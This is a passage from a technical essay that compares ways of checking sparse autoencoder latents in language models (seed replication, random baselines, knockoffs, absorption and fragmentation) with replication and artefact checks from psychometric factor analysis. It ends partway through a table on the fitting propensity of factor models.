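Of these studies, this one comes closest to a test on new data, but it compares dictionaries trained on different amounts of text, whereas split halves are equal in size. A second reference dictionary, trained on 500 million fresh tokens, would show how much agreement is possible. The runs may also have shared their starting values. In two of the three matched pairs the paper gives as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if thousands of latents had started independently. If the runs did share starting values, the percentages probably overstate how well latents would replicate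 in a run with an independent start.

More training also helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of their GPT-2 dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable units levelled off at about 8 percent.

Another approach is to change the loss. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. The share of live latents that agreed across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

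Most of this improvement comes from a smaller denominator. In the setting the authors examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. The reproducible share rose from 2 percent of 16,384 latents (about 330) to 35 percent of 1,699 (about 600), so the number of reproducible latents only roughly doubled. The authors suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, much as a psychologist improves replication by extracting fewer factors. Training an ordinary dictionary with about 1,700 latents would test this, but they left that comparison to future work.

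Their baseline also shows that such percentages are hard to compare across papers. They studied the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, but without the penalty, fewer than 10 percent of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7. The two groups used different dictionary sizes and training settings. A stability figure depends on the whole training setup, so a researcher comparing two dictionary sizes needs to keep everything else the same.

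### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Parallel analysis uses a data set with the same shape as the real one but no structure. The closest counterpart for SAEs is a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on copies with randomised weights. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to predict where the latent was active. The descriptions were often about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes.

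A random model still turns the same word into the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can learn latents for particular words. When Heap and colleagues instead gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the accuracy of the descriptions fell to near chance. That control is closer to Horn's shuffled columns. The random model is a narrower test of whether a latent reflects what the language model learned or only what was in the text.

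Other measurements do separate trained models from random ones. Latents from random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while latents from the later layers of trained models responded to more varied words. The share of stable latents also fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, although many latents still had accurate descriptions.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with partly random baselines. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. Another, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move but kept its cosine with its random start at 0.8 or above. The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on how accurately descriptions of latents predicted their activity (0.87 against 0.90 for the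 trained SAEs), on identifying a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

The soft-frozen baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36 percent of its squared length in a learned direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions have cosines of around 0.02, that is ample to represent a real feature. With completely fixed directions, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a trained one, and its editing score fell to about 0.6. Its score for single concepts barely changed. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often match a concept by chance, so that score cannot show that training found the concept.

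A full parallel analysis for latents would need a measurement that random models score poorly on, and the reappearance rate is a good candidate. A researcher could compute the rate for latents in dictionaries trained on a random model, take the 95th percentile, and keep only the latents in the real dictionary whose rates exceed it. This is still a proposal. Researchers have so far used random baselines to test their scores, and nobody appears to have used them to choose a dictionary size.

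### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Lucky fits also arise when a researcher searches a dictionary for latents related to a label. If none of 32,768 latents has anything to do with sentiment, a test with a 5 percent false positive rate will still pick out about 1,600. The knockoff method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to SAEs.

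The researcher creates a synthetic copy, or knockoff, of each latent's activations. The knockoffs correlate with one another and with the other latents just as the originals do, but the researcher generates them without looking at the labels. A single model then predicts the labels from originals and knockoffs together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight on its knockoff, the statistic is

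$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

For a latent that adds nothing to the prediction, original and knockoff are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. Let $N_-(t)$ be the number of latents with a statistic of $-t$ or lower, and $N_+(t)$ the number with a statistic of $t$ or higher. Then $N_-(t)$ estimates how many useless latents $N_+(t)$ includes. To keep the false discovery rate at $q$, the researcher selects every latent at or above the smallest threshold $t$ for which

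$$1 + N_-(t) \;\le\; q\, N_+(t) .$$

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M dictionary on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. With $q$ set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. Under the formula, at most 11 latents could have scored below −0.158.

Enkhbayar calls the other 383 latents noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can be real and still not be selected. A latent for French text could have no bearing on the sentiment of English reviews, and a weak signal could have missed the threshold. The guarantee holds only on average over repeated use, so more than 10 percent of the 129 selected latents may be false discoveries. It also requires an accurate model of how the latents vary together, and Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a doubtful choice for activations that are often exactly zero. Keeping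 only the most active latents also excludes rarely active ones, which are the hardest to check in any other way.

Knockoffs complement replication. They test whether a latent carries information about something outside the dictionary, but not whether the latent would reappear in another training run.

### Replication and validity

A comparability coefficient of 0.99 shows that a factor is a stable product of these items in this population, but the factor can still describe personality poorly. If a questionnaire contained five rewordings of "Make friends easily", they would form a narrow factor that reappeared in every half-sample, because every half-sample would include the same five items. According to ackwards, splitting one sample also cannot show that a factor would appear in a different population.

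Comparing seeds has the same weakness. Every run uses the same loss, text and language model, so a distortion that comes from any of these will come back too. If the loss rewards merging two features that often occur together, ten seeds may produce the same merged latent. The synthetic experiments by Choi and colleagues are encouraging. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and agreement between activations correlated 0.99 with recovery of the true activations. But they drew and activated the directions independently, so the experiments leave out the related features that would push every run toward the same mistake.

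A latent that fails to replicate may still be meaningful. A rare concept may have a latent in one dictionary but not in the next, as happened with the Supreme Court citations. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, where some features were far more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Keeping only the latents that appear in every run would also favour common features.

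## Recognising units produced by the method

A unit that replicates can still be an artefact, so psychologists also examine how a factor relates to its items and to factors at other levels. SAEs need similar checks because the sparsity penalty can produce latents that match no single feature of the language model. Some of these latents are predictable from simple arithmetic.

### Signs of an artefactual factor

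Forbes described several signs that a factor may be an artefact, and ackwards computes three of them. One is having too few defining items, which the package flags when fewer than three items load more heavily on the factor than on any other. Two items give only one correlation, which is not enough to determine two loadings, whereas three items give three correlations for three loadings.

Another sign is that a factor appears at only one level, meaning its strongest correlation with any factor one level up or down is below 0.5. The last sign is that items separate into different factors and then merge at a deeper level. Factors normally divide as the analyst extracts more of them, so the rotation may have reshuffled these items.

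On the 25-item questionnaire, none of the 15 components shows either of the first two signs, and two show the third. One of these joins conscientiousness with openness at level three, and was also the weakest at its level in the split-half test. The other is one of the two components that the first divides into at level four. It looks sound, since every level-four component passed the split-half test and both components from the division continue almost unchanged at level five. A sign is therefore a reason to look at a component's items, but does not prove that the method produced the component.

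Psychologists also compare loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient, the cosine between two factors' lists of loadings. For components, the loadings are $Rw$, where $w$ holds the weights and $R$ is the correlation matrix, so the coefficient is

$$\phi(a,b) = \frac{w_a^{\top} R^2 w_b}{\sqrt{(w_a^{\top} R^2 w_a)(w_b^{\top} R^2 w_b)}} .$$

The correlation between scores has $R$ where this formula has $R^2$. The extra $R$ gives more weight to the directions in which people's answers vary most, so the two measures can disagree. In the four-variable example, the single component correlates 0.707 with each rotated component whether the two pairs of items have much in common or almost nothing. The congruence is 0.79 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so unlike the correlation, it depends on the strength of the general factor.

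High congruence between factors at distant levels may mean that the deeper factor repeats an earlier loading pattern, but a real trait that persists across levels would also produce it. The highest value on the questionnaire, 0.99, is between the emotional stability factors at levels three and five, and only the content of the items can show which explanation applies.

For this reason, the package marks redundant factors automatically but never does so for artefacts. Its documentation attributes this policy to Forbes's concern about investigator degrees of freedom, the choices that let an analyst steer a result after seeing the data. It gives two versions of the reason, that judging factors by hand introduces such choices and that automating the judgment would create more of them. Both can be true, because someone would still have to choose the thresholds for an automatic rule, and a fixed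 rule would make that choice harder to notice.

### Artefacts that come from the items

Two near-duplicate items are enough to create a narrow factor. Suppose two of 25 items are rewordings of one statement, correlate 0.8 with each other and are unrelated to the other items. They produce an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, well above the 1.37 that noise would produce with 875 people. The rule about too few items would catch this pair but miss five such rewordings. Those five would produce an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, larger than that of every component in the real questionnaire except the first. Forbes and colleagues merged near-duplicate symptoms for this reason.

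Wording some items positively and others negatively can split a single trait into two factors. For example, a questionnaire might have four positive and four negative statements about one trait, and some people might tend to agree with whatever they read. If the trait accounts for 40 percent of the variance in each answer and this tendency for 10 percent, two statements worded in the same direction correlate 0.5, and two worded in opposite directions correlate −0.3. The trait then has an eigenvalue of 3.7, and the tendency to agree has one of 1.3, which is above the maximum of about 1.2 expected from noise with 875 people.

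An analyst would keep both components, and varimax would rotate them by 45 degrees. Each positive statement would then load 0.77 on one component and −0.20 on the other, and each negative statement the reverse, so the result would look like two traits. Extraversion in the questionnaire did not split this way, since "Make friends easily" and "Find it difficult to approach others" have large loadings of opposite sign on the same component.

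The choice of items also limits which factors can appear. Gerard Saucier showed this in 1997 with English words that describe people. A list restricted to lasting dispositions yields the Big Five, but a broader list that includes physical and strongly evaluative words adds factors for attractiveness and for extreme negative judgments. An analyst who studied only the narrower list would have no reason to suspect that the other factors existed.

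Some psychologists have asked whether the linear model causes splitting. In 2022, two researchers compared linear factor analysis with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the answers into a few latents and then rebuilds them. Unlike an SAE, it has fewer latents than inputs, and its penalty pushes every latent towards an independent normal distribution. To find out which items belonged to a factor, they set that factor to zero and measured how much worse each item's reconstruction became.

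They used answers from 18,779 people to 240 items written for HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to revised versions of the Big Five. When they extracted 14 linear factors, only extraversion and agreeableness stayed whole, and 12 of the 14 still had a sizeable effect on more than five items. The autoencoder gave nine factors that reappeared in all ten training runs, with an average congruence above 0.97. Giving it 14 latents left the main factors mostly unchanged and added several that had little effect on any item.

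The researchers concluded that personality items relate to traits in a non-linear way, which forces a linear method to keep splitting. The penalty could also explain the result, because a latent that hardly improves the reconstruction can lower the penalty by carrying no information, so surplus latents fade out. The comparison changed both the penalty and the linearity, so it cannot separate their effects. The test across ten runs covered only the autoencoder.

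The autoencoder's factors also depended on the choice of items. On a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, it produced seven stable factors and split openness into imagination and a factor for vocabulary and quick understanding. One of the seven was too weak for the researchers to name.

### Composition

Leask and colleagues illustrate composition with coloured shapes, and their example also shows how much penalty composition saves. Suppose the model represents each colour and each shape by a direction of length one, all at right angles. A blue square is then the sum of two directions and has length √2. The dictionary with six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, activates "blue" and "square" at 1 each, for a penalty of 2. The dictionary with nine latents, one for each coloured shape, activates a single latent at √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the object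 exactly, so the larger one has the lower loss.

With more attributes, composition reduces the penalty further but needs more latents. Objects with four attributes, each with ten possible values, need either 40 latents with four active at a time or 10,000 latents with one active. Using 10,000 latents lowers the penalty from 4 to 2. A small dictionary can't hold 10,000 combinations, so composition should become more common as dictionaries grow.

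Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, pointed out that latents for combinations can also displace latents for rare features. In an example with three features and three latents, the first two features often occur together and the third is rare. The dictionary could use one latent for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for the two together, leaving none for the third. With a penalty constant of 0.1, compared with giving each feature its own latent, this lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the first two features occur together and raises it by 0.90 each time the third occurs. The total loss falls if the pair occurs more than about 16 times as often as the rare feature, which is plausible for a common phrase and an obscure topic.

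This account also fits the family of latents for "the" in technical text. A model might represent "the", mathematical prose and topology as three separate features. A small dictionary could then learn a latent for "the" combined with mathematics, and a larger dictionary could learn one for "the" combined with mathematics and topology. The latents would become more specific even though the model's features had not changed. The meta-SAE results, in which a latent for Einstein breaks down into more general parts, also support this account.

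Till proposed penalising pairs of decoder directions that are not at right angles. A reader who tried this on a dictionary of 8,192 latents found that the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. The penalty could do harm where the model's own features overlap. Nor is a combination always an artefact, because a model may use "blue square" for something that it uses neither "blue" nor "square" for alone.

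### Absorption

Unlike composition, absorption needs no extra latents. It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. Suppose the two features are orthogonal directions of length one. When both are present, the sparsity penalty is 2 if each has its own latent, but 1.41 if a single latent points halfway between them, and the reconstruction is the same. The dictionary can therefore lower its loss by adding the S direction to the "short" latent and keeping the "starts with S" latent inactive on that word. The "starts with S" latent then has an exception that is hard to predict from its other examples.

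Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that every step towards this arrangement lowers the penalty. Let $p$ and $c$ be the parent and child directions, and let $\delta$ run from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption. The parent latent has encoder direction $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$. The child latent has encoder direction $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$. When both features are present, the latents activate at $1-\delta$ and 1, and the decoder returns

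$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c .$$

The reconstruction is exact for every value of $\delta$. It is also exact when only the parent feature is present, because the parent latent then activates at 1 and the child latent at 0.

In the proof, the total activation is $2-\delta$ when both features are present, so full absorption halves the penalty. This saving is too large for a standard SAE, because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than one. Shrinking that direction back to length one raises the latent's activation by the same factor, which makes the penalty

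$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2} .$$

This falls from 2 to 1.41. Its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is negative for every $\delta$, so the conclusion still holds. Training can reach full absorption without the loss increasing along the way.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature (the child) occur only when another (the parent) did, keeping the child's overall rate the same. The child's latent took on the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present.

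Absorption was partial when the features were less regular. When the parent's strength varied, its latent activated at about 0.22 instead of 1, and did not activate at all when the parent was weaker than usual. When 5 percent of the child's occurrences came without the parent, the parent latent still reached 0.67.

Geometry limits how many exceptions one latent can have. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single ReLU latent can pick out a set of inputs only if a flat boundary separates that set from everything else. A latent for words that start with S, except "short", must therefore put "short" on the same side of the boundary as words that start with other letters. A few exceptions should be easy to arrange in a space with thousands of dimensions, but many scattered ones would be harder.

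### Measuring absorption with first letters

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a feature whose correct value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name it and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read it from the activations. They then looked for latents in DeepMind's public dictionaries that also detected first letters.

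In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the main latent for S responded to most words that start with S but not to "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" as the main latent otherwise would. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter more than removing any other latent. After the researchers took the S direction out of the "short" latent, removing that latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that appears to be about a single word.

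Their absorption rate generalises this case. For each letter, they first find the latents that detect it, adding another latent as long as it raises F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. This step allows for ordinary splitting, as in one dictionary where separate latents respond to capital and lower-case L and together detect the letter as a single latent otherwise would. The researchers then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents is active.

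For each such token, they estimate the effect of removing every active latent. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction and its effect is clearly larger than the next largest. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries for two other models. In the Gemma dictionaries, the rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The effect of size was measured at only two sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which is enough to show a difference but not the shape of the relationship. Both results are consistent with absorption reducing the number of active latents. A larger dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb a general one, and stronger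 pressure for sparsity increases the benefit of having fewer latents active.

The rate probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents together represent the parent's feature or where the parent is only weakened. It also does not work in Gemma's last layers. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so removing a latent at the original word has little effect.

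Raising L0 reduces absorption but creates other errors. Latents tended to miss examples of their letter when the dictionary's L0 was low, and to respond to other letters as well when it was high. Shi and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their survey, where too few active latents encourage mixtures of correlated features and too many allow a different kind of mixture.

### Fragmentation

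We have assumed so far that each feature is a single direction, but some features need several dimensions. For example, the days of the week lie roughly on a circle in some language models, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. An SAE has to describe such a circle with separate directions, and it can use many more than the circle needs.

Four latents are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius one. Each axis needs two because activations cannot be negative. A point midway between two axes then needs two latents at 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41. Adding a latent that points at it would reduce the penalty to 1. The table shows the effect of adding evenly spaced latents.

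| Latents on the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Average penalty with exact reconstruction | Largest error if only one latent may be active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.273 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 1.055 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 1.013 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 1.003 | 0.10 |

Each doubling lowers the penalty by less than the last, and neighbouring latents become almost parallel. A researcher comparing these dictionaries would see a feature split repeatedly, although the circle had not changed.

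Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove two general versions of this result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. In the first, a feature fills $d$ dimensions and at most $k < d$ latents may be active for it. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, the dictionary needs at least a constant times $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$ latents. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies this minimum by 32 with one active latent and by 4 with two. With six active latents, six directions suffice.

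The second proof shows that, under an L1 penalty, adding any other direction in a feature's subspace lowers the loss, even when the dictionary already has a full set of axes for that feature. The proof assumes a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, a moderate penalty and the best possible activations for each input. Only the first result applies to TopK training.

In their experiment with artificial data, reducing L0 from 64 to 32 in a TopK dictionary raised the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the number stayed at about eight.

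A dictionary can also use many latents for a direction because it has large variance. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents for one direction, which had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token of a text. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. Psychologists avoid a similar problem by standardising the items, so that an item with a wide range of answers cannot dominate the analysis.

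As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi use a group of directions as the unit instead of a single latent. Their dictionary for GPT-2 has 4,096 groups of six directions. On each token it keeps the 20 groups with the strongest response and lets all six directions in each of them vary freely. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. They prove that, for a single feature under idealised conditions, the best solution puts the whole feature into one group.

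They compared this design with three kinds of ordinary dictionary that had the same number of directions.

| Measure on GPT-2 | Groups of six | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, main latents inactive | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for families such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in telling family members apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Share of language-model loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
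| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups fragment families less but reconstruct slightly worse and are harder to describe in words. The family score is also somewhat biased towards them, because it measures the combined contribution of a group's six directions but scores the latents of ordinary dictionaries one at a time. Shrinking the groups to two directions raised family absorption to 43.4 percent, almost the level of the best ordinary dictionary. The first-letter test is fairer because it scores single directions in every dictionary. On that test, groups of two did nearly as well as groups of six.

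### When splitting or absorption is optimal

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. Under these conditions, no latent can be active only when another is, unless the two have the same direction. A dictionary with one latent for dogs and another for labradors breaks this rule, so training should not converge to it.

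Splitting and absorption both turn a hierarchy into categories that never overlap. The dictionary can split "dog" into a latent for each breed, or it can keep a "dog" latent that fires only for dogs not covered by a more specific latent, which is absorption. On this account, absorption is a form of splitting in which one category is everything left over. It also follows that the splitting of base64 is not evidence that the language model lacks a general base64 feature.

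The same theory predicts that splitting has no natural stopping point. If two latents are active on an input, a new latent that points at that input can reconstruct it with less total activation. Given enough latents, the best dictionary has one for every direction in which the data lie, ignoring inputs so close to the centre that the penalty outweighs the benefit of encoding them. The number of latents in a very large dictionary would then reflect how varied the training text is.

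Splitting can also be the more expensive choice. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family whose members share a parent direction of length one and each add a direction of their own with length $\alpha$. Suppose $k$ members are present at once and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents for the members cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One parent latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

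$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.375 for three, and it approaches 0.25 as the number grows. A single member has no threshold, because its own latent incurs the same penalty as the parent's and leaves no error. Features that appear one at a time, such as the identity of the current word, should therefore split, while features that often appear together may stay merged. The paper also calls the merged outcome absorption, although here the parent replaces its children, the reverse of the first-letter case.

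In artificial data, TopK dictionaries switched from one arrangement to the other near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160M, is less direct. The researchers had to replace their preregistered measure because it depended mostly on the size of a word family. The new measure showed the predicted pattern in held-out families but not in randomly assembled ones.

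These theories describe the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only when a parent feature did. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a parent with its child. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but the best match for a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of active units was also at least ten times the true share.

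Doubling the training time in one setting made no difference, and a faster training method gave the same result across a much larger range of settings. Plascencia's densest data had about eight features present at once, far more than in the four-feature experiment where absorption appeared clearly. The theory may therefore be a good guide only when few features are present together.

### Matching the artefacts to the signs

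Psychologists' signs cover these artefacts only in part. The pairings below are proposals.

| SAE artefact | Nearest sign in factor analysis | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Items that separate and then merge | Fair; a blue-square latent brings together tokens that had separate "blue" and "square" latents |
| Absorption | None of Forbes's signs | Poor; the nearest idea is a scale that works for most people but fails for one group |
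| Fragmentation | High Tucker congruence, applied within one level | Partial; it finds close neighbours but not the far side of a circle |

Absorption has no real counterpart in factor analysis. Factor scores are weighted sums, so a narrower factor cannot take over and reduce a person's extraversion score to zero. Researchers can instead look for a mismatch between the parent's encoder and decoder directions in the SAE. In the derivation above, full absorption changes the encoder direction to $p - c$ but leaves the decoder direction at $p$, so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this kind of mismatch to detect absorption, but they note that the mismatch can have other causes.

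This form of fragmentation cannot occur in component analysis, because components at one level are uncorrelated and a plane can contain only two of them, however many the analyst extracts. Within one dictionary, a cluster of latents with high cosines may be a fragmented feature or a set of related features that share part of their direction.

The other two signs would mislead researchers who applied them unchanged to latents. A latent with few defining tokens may represent a rare concept, which a large dictionary is meant to capture. A latent with no link to those in a dictionary of neighbouring size may be new rather than false. For example, the latent for "make sure" had no close match in the smaller dictionary, yet latents like it reduced the reconstruction error when Leask and colleagues added them.

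### Training text as an item pool

Neurons correspond to questionnaire items in the formal comparison, but they are fixed once the language model exists. The text used to train the dictionary therefore has much of the effect that the choice of items has in psychology. It determines which distinctions occur often enough for the dictionary to learn a latent for them.

Templeton and colleagues found a threshold of about one occurrence in 12 million tokens for their largest dictionary. A concept that occurs once in every million tokens of computer code, and nowhere else, would pass that threshold only if code made up more than about 8 percent of the training text. Repeated documents could act like near-duplicate items, because a licence notice copied into thousands of files would make its phrases common enough to get their own latents.

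Which features are nested also depends on the text. Dorrell tested the condition for an optimal dictionary on a GPT-2 SAE trained on English web text. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents, no pair violated it on that text or on English Wikipedia, but some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent responds to French loan words in English text. On French text it is active much more widely, including whenever a certain grammatical latent is active, so two latents that were separate in English become parent and child in French.

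Because that experiment applies a finished dictionary to new text, it shows that the pattern of overlap among latents depends on the text, but not which latents training on a different mix would have produced. A direct test would train dictionaries of the same size from the same seed on mixes with, say, 5, 20 and 50 percent code, keeping the number of tokens and L0 equal. If a general latent for code split only in the mixes with more code, the split would reflect the choice of text, much as Saucier's additional factors reflected the choice of words.

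## Building the hierarchy into the model

Goldberg's and Forbes's methods fit each level separately and link the results afterwards, as do comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. An analyst can instead fit one model that contains both broad and narrow units and estimates the links between them. The links can then be tested against the data, unless the model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Psychologists have fitted such models since the 1950s, and several groups have done so with SAEs since 2025.

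### Higher-order and bifactor models

A higher-order model starts with narrow factors that may correlate, then explains their correlations with a broader factor, much as the narrow factors explain the correlations among items. Suppose a questionnaire measures three narrow traits, A, B and C, which load 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on a general factor. The correlation between A and B must then be 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63, and the same calculation gives 0.45 for A and C and 0.35 for B and C.

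In this model the general factor affects an item only through the item's narrow trait. In 1957 Schmid and Leiman showed how to rewrite the model so that each item has a direct loading on the general factor. The method divides each narrow trait into the part that the general factor explains and a remainder, called a specific factor. If item $i$ has a loading of $\lambda_i$ on trait $k$, and trait $k$ has a loading of $\gamma_k$ on the general factor $g$, then

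$$x_i = \lambda_i \gamma_k\, g + \lambda_i \sqrt{1-\gamma_k^2}\; s_k + \epsilon_i ,$$

where $s_k$ is the specific factor, which is uncorrelated with $g$. The table applies the formula to two items from each trait.

| Item | Loading on its narrow trait | Loading on the general factor | Loading on the specific factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first item | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| A, second item | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
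| B, first item | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| B, second item | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| C, first item | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| C, second item | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The Schmid–Leiman transformation shows how much of what a trait's items share with one another belongs to the general factor. The share is 81 percent in trait A but only 25 percent in trait C. The transformation does not change the fit, because the new loadings imply the same correlations among items as the old ones.

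The two items of trait A also have the same ratio of general to specific loading, about two to one. A higher-order model requires all items of the same trait to share this ratio. A bifactor model estimates both loadings separately for every item, so one item of trait A could load almost entirely on the general factor and another almost entirely on the specific one. With nine items, three for each trait, the higher-order model has 12 loadings to estimate and the bifactor model has 18. The higher-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model fits every sample at least as well.

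### What a confirmatory model can reject

Analysts usually decide in advance which items may load on which factors, and fix the other loadings at zero. This makes the model confirmatory, because it implies a pattern of correlations that the data may not show.

The four-variable example, with correlations of 0.6 within each pair of items and 0.2 across pairs, shows how a factor model differs from a bass-ackwards diagram. If a single factor explained all four items, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. The product of the two within-pair correlations would then equal the product of two cross-pair correlations that together cover all four items, because both contain the same four loadings. In the example these products are 0.36 and 0.04, so a test on a reasonably large sample would reject the single-factor model, whereas the bass-ackwards diagram puts a single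 component at the top whatever the correlations are.

A model with one factor per pair does fit, and estimates the correlation between the two factors as 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. When the cross-pair correlation is 0.01, the estimate falls to 0.02, but the arrows in the bass-ackwards diagram stay at 0.707.

Neither result shows whether a general factor lies above the two narrow ones. A correlation of 0.33 could come from loadings on a general factor of 0.58 and 0.58, or of 0.9 and 0.37. Three narrow factors have three correlations, which are just enough to determine the three loadings but not to test the model. An analyst needs at least four narrow factors to test whether one general factor accounts for their correlations, because four factors have six correlations and only four loadings.

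Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist behind Replication Index, applied a confirmatory model to Wright and colleagues' data on maladaptive traits. The data come from the PID-5, an inventory with 25 scales, which Wright and colleagues summarised with five correlated factors. Schimmack's first model arranges the factors in four levels and lets the top two factors correlate freely. They correlate at only 0.11, so they share about 1 percent of their variance, whereas the bass-ackwards diagram of the same data had seemed to show a strong general factor.

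The model fits well, with a chi-squared value (a measure of total misfit) of 2.51 on two degrees of freedom. If the model were true, chance alone would produce at least this much misfit 29 percent of the time. But with two degrees of freedom, the fit tests only two constraints. The 25 scales have 300 correlations, so Schimmack must have modelled the ten correlations among the five factors instead and estimated eight parameters from them.

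Schimmack then fitted a second model, with a general factor at the top and high loadings on it. Its chi-squared value is also 2.51 on two degrees of freedom. The model accounts for the weak correlations between negative affect and the externalising traits by adding a negative link that offsets the general factor. The same ten correlations are therefore compatible with two nearly unrelated factors and with a strong general one. Schimmack acknowledges that good fit does not show that either model is true, and that a general factor could reflect how people respond to questionnaires. The 0.11 is good evidence that the data do not require a general factor, but does not rule one out.

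Confirmatory modeling can also become exploratory. For a different questionnaire, Schimmack began with a model in which each item had one loading, then added loadings and correlations wherever the software indicated they would improve the fit. The final model scored 0.775 on the comparative fit index, below the usual standard of 0.95. Schimmack kept it because another index looked good and the remaining misfit seemed to come from small loadings, but someone less committed to the model could have rejected it.

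### Fitting propensity

Hundreds of studies have cited the good fit of bifactor models as evidence for a general factor of psychopathology. That evidence is weaker the more often the same model would fit data of any kind, a tendency the statistician Kristopher Preacher called fitting propensity in 2006. It depends on both the number of parameters and how the model arranges them, but many fit indices correct only for the number.

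To separate the two influences, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, compared models with equal numbers of parameters. They drew 10,000 correlation matrices for 16 variables, with every possible matrix equally likely, and fitted each model to all of them. They counted how often the discrepancy between model and data fell below a fixed threshold.

| Models compared | Parameters in each | Share of random matrices below the threshold |
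|---|---|---|
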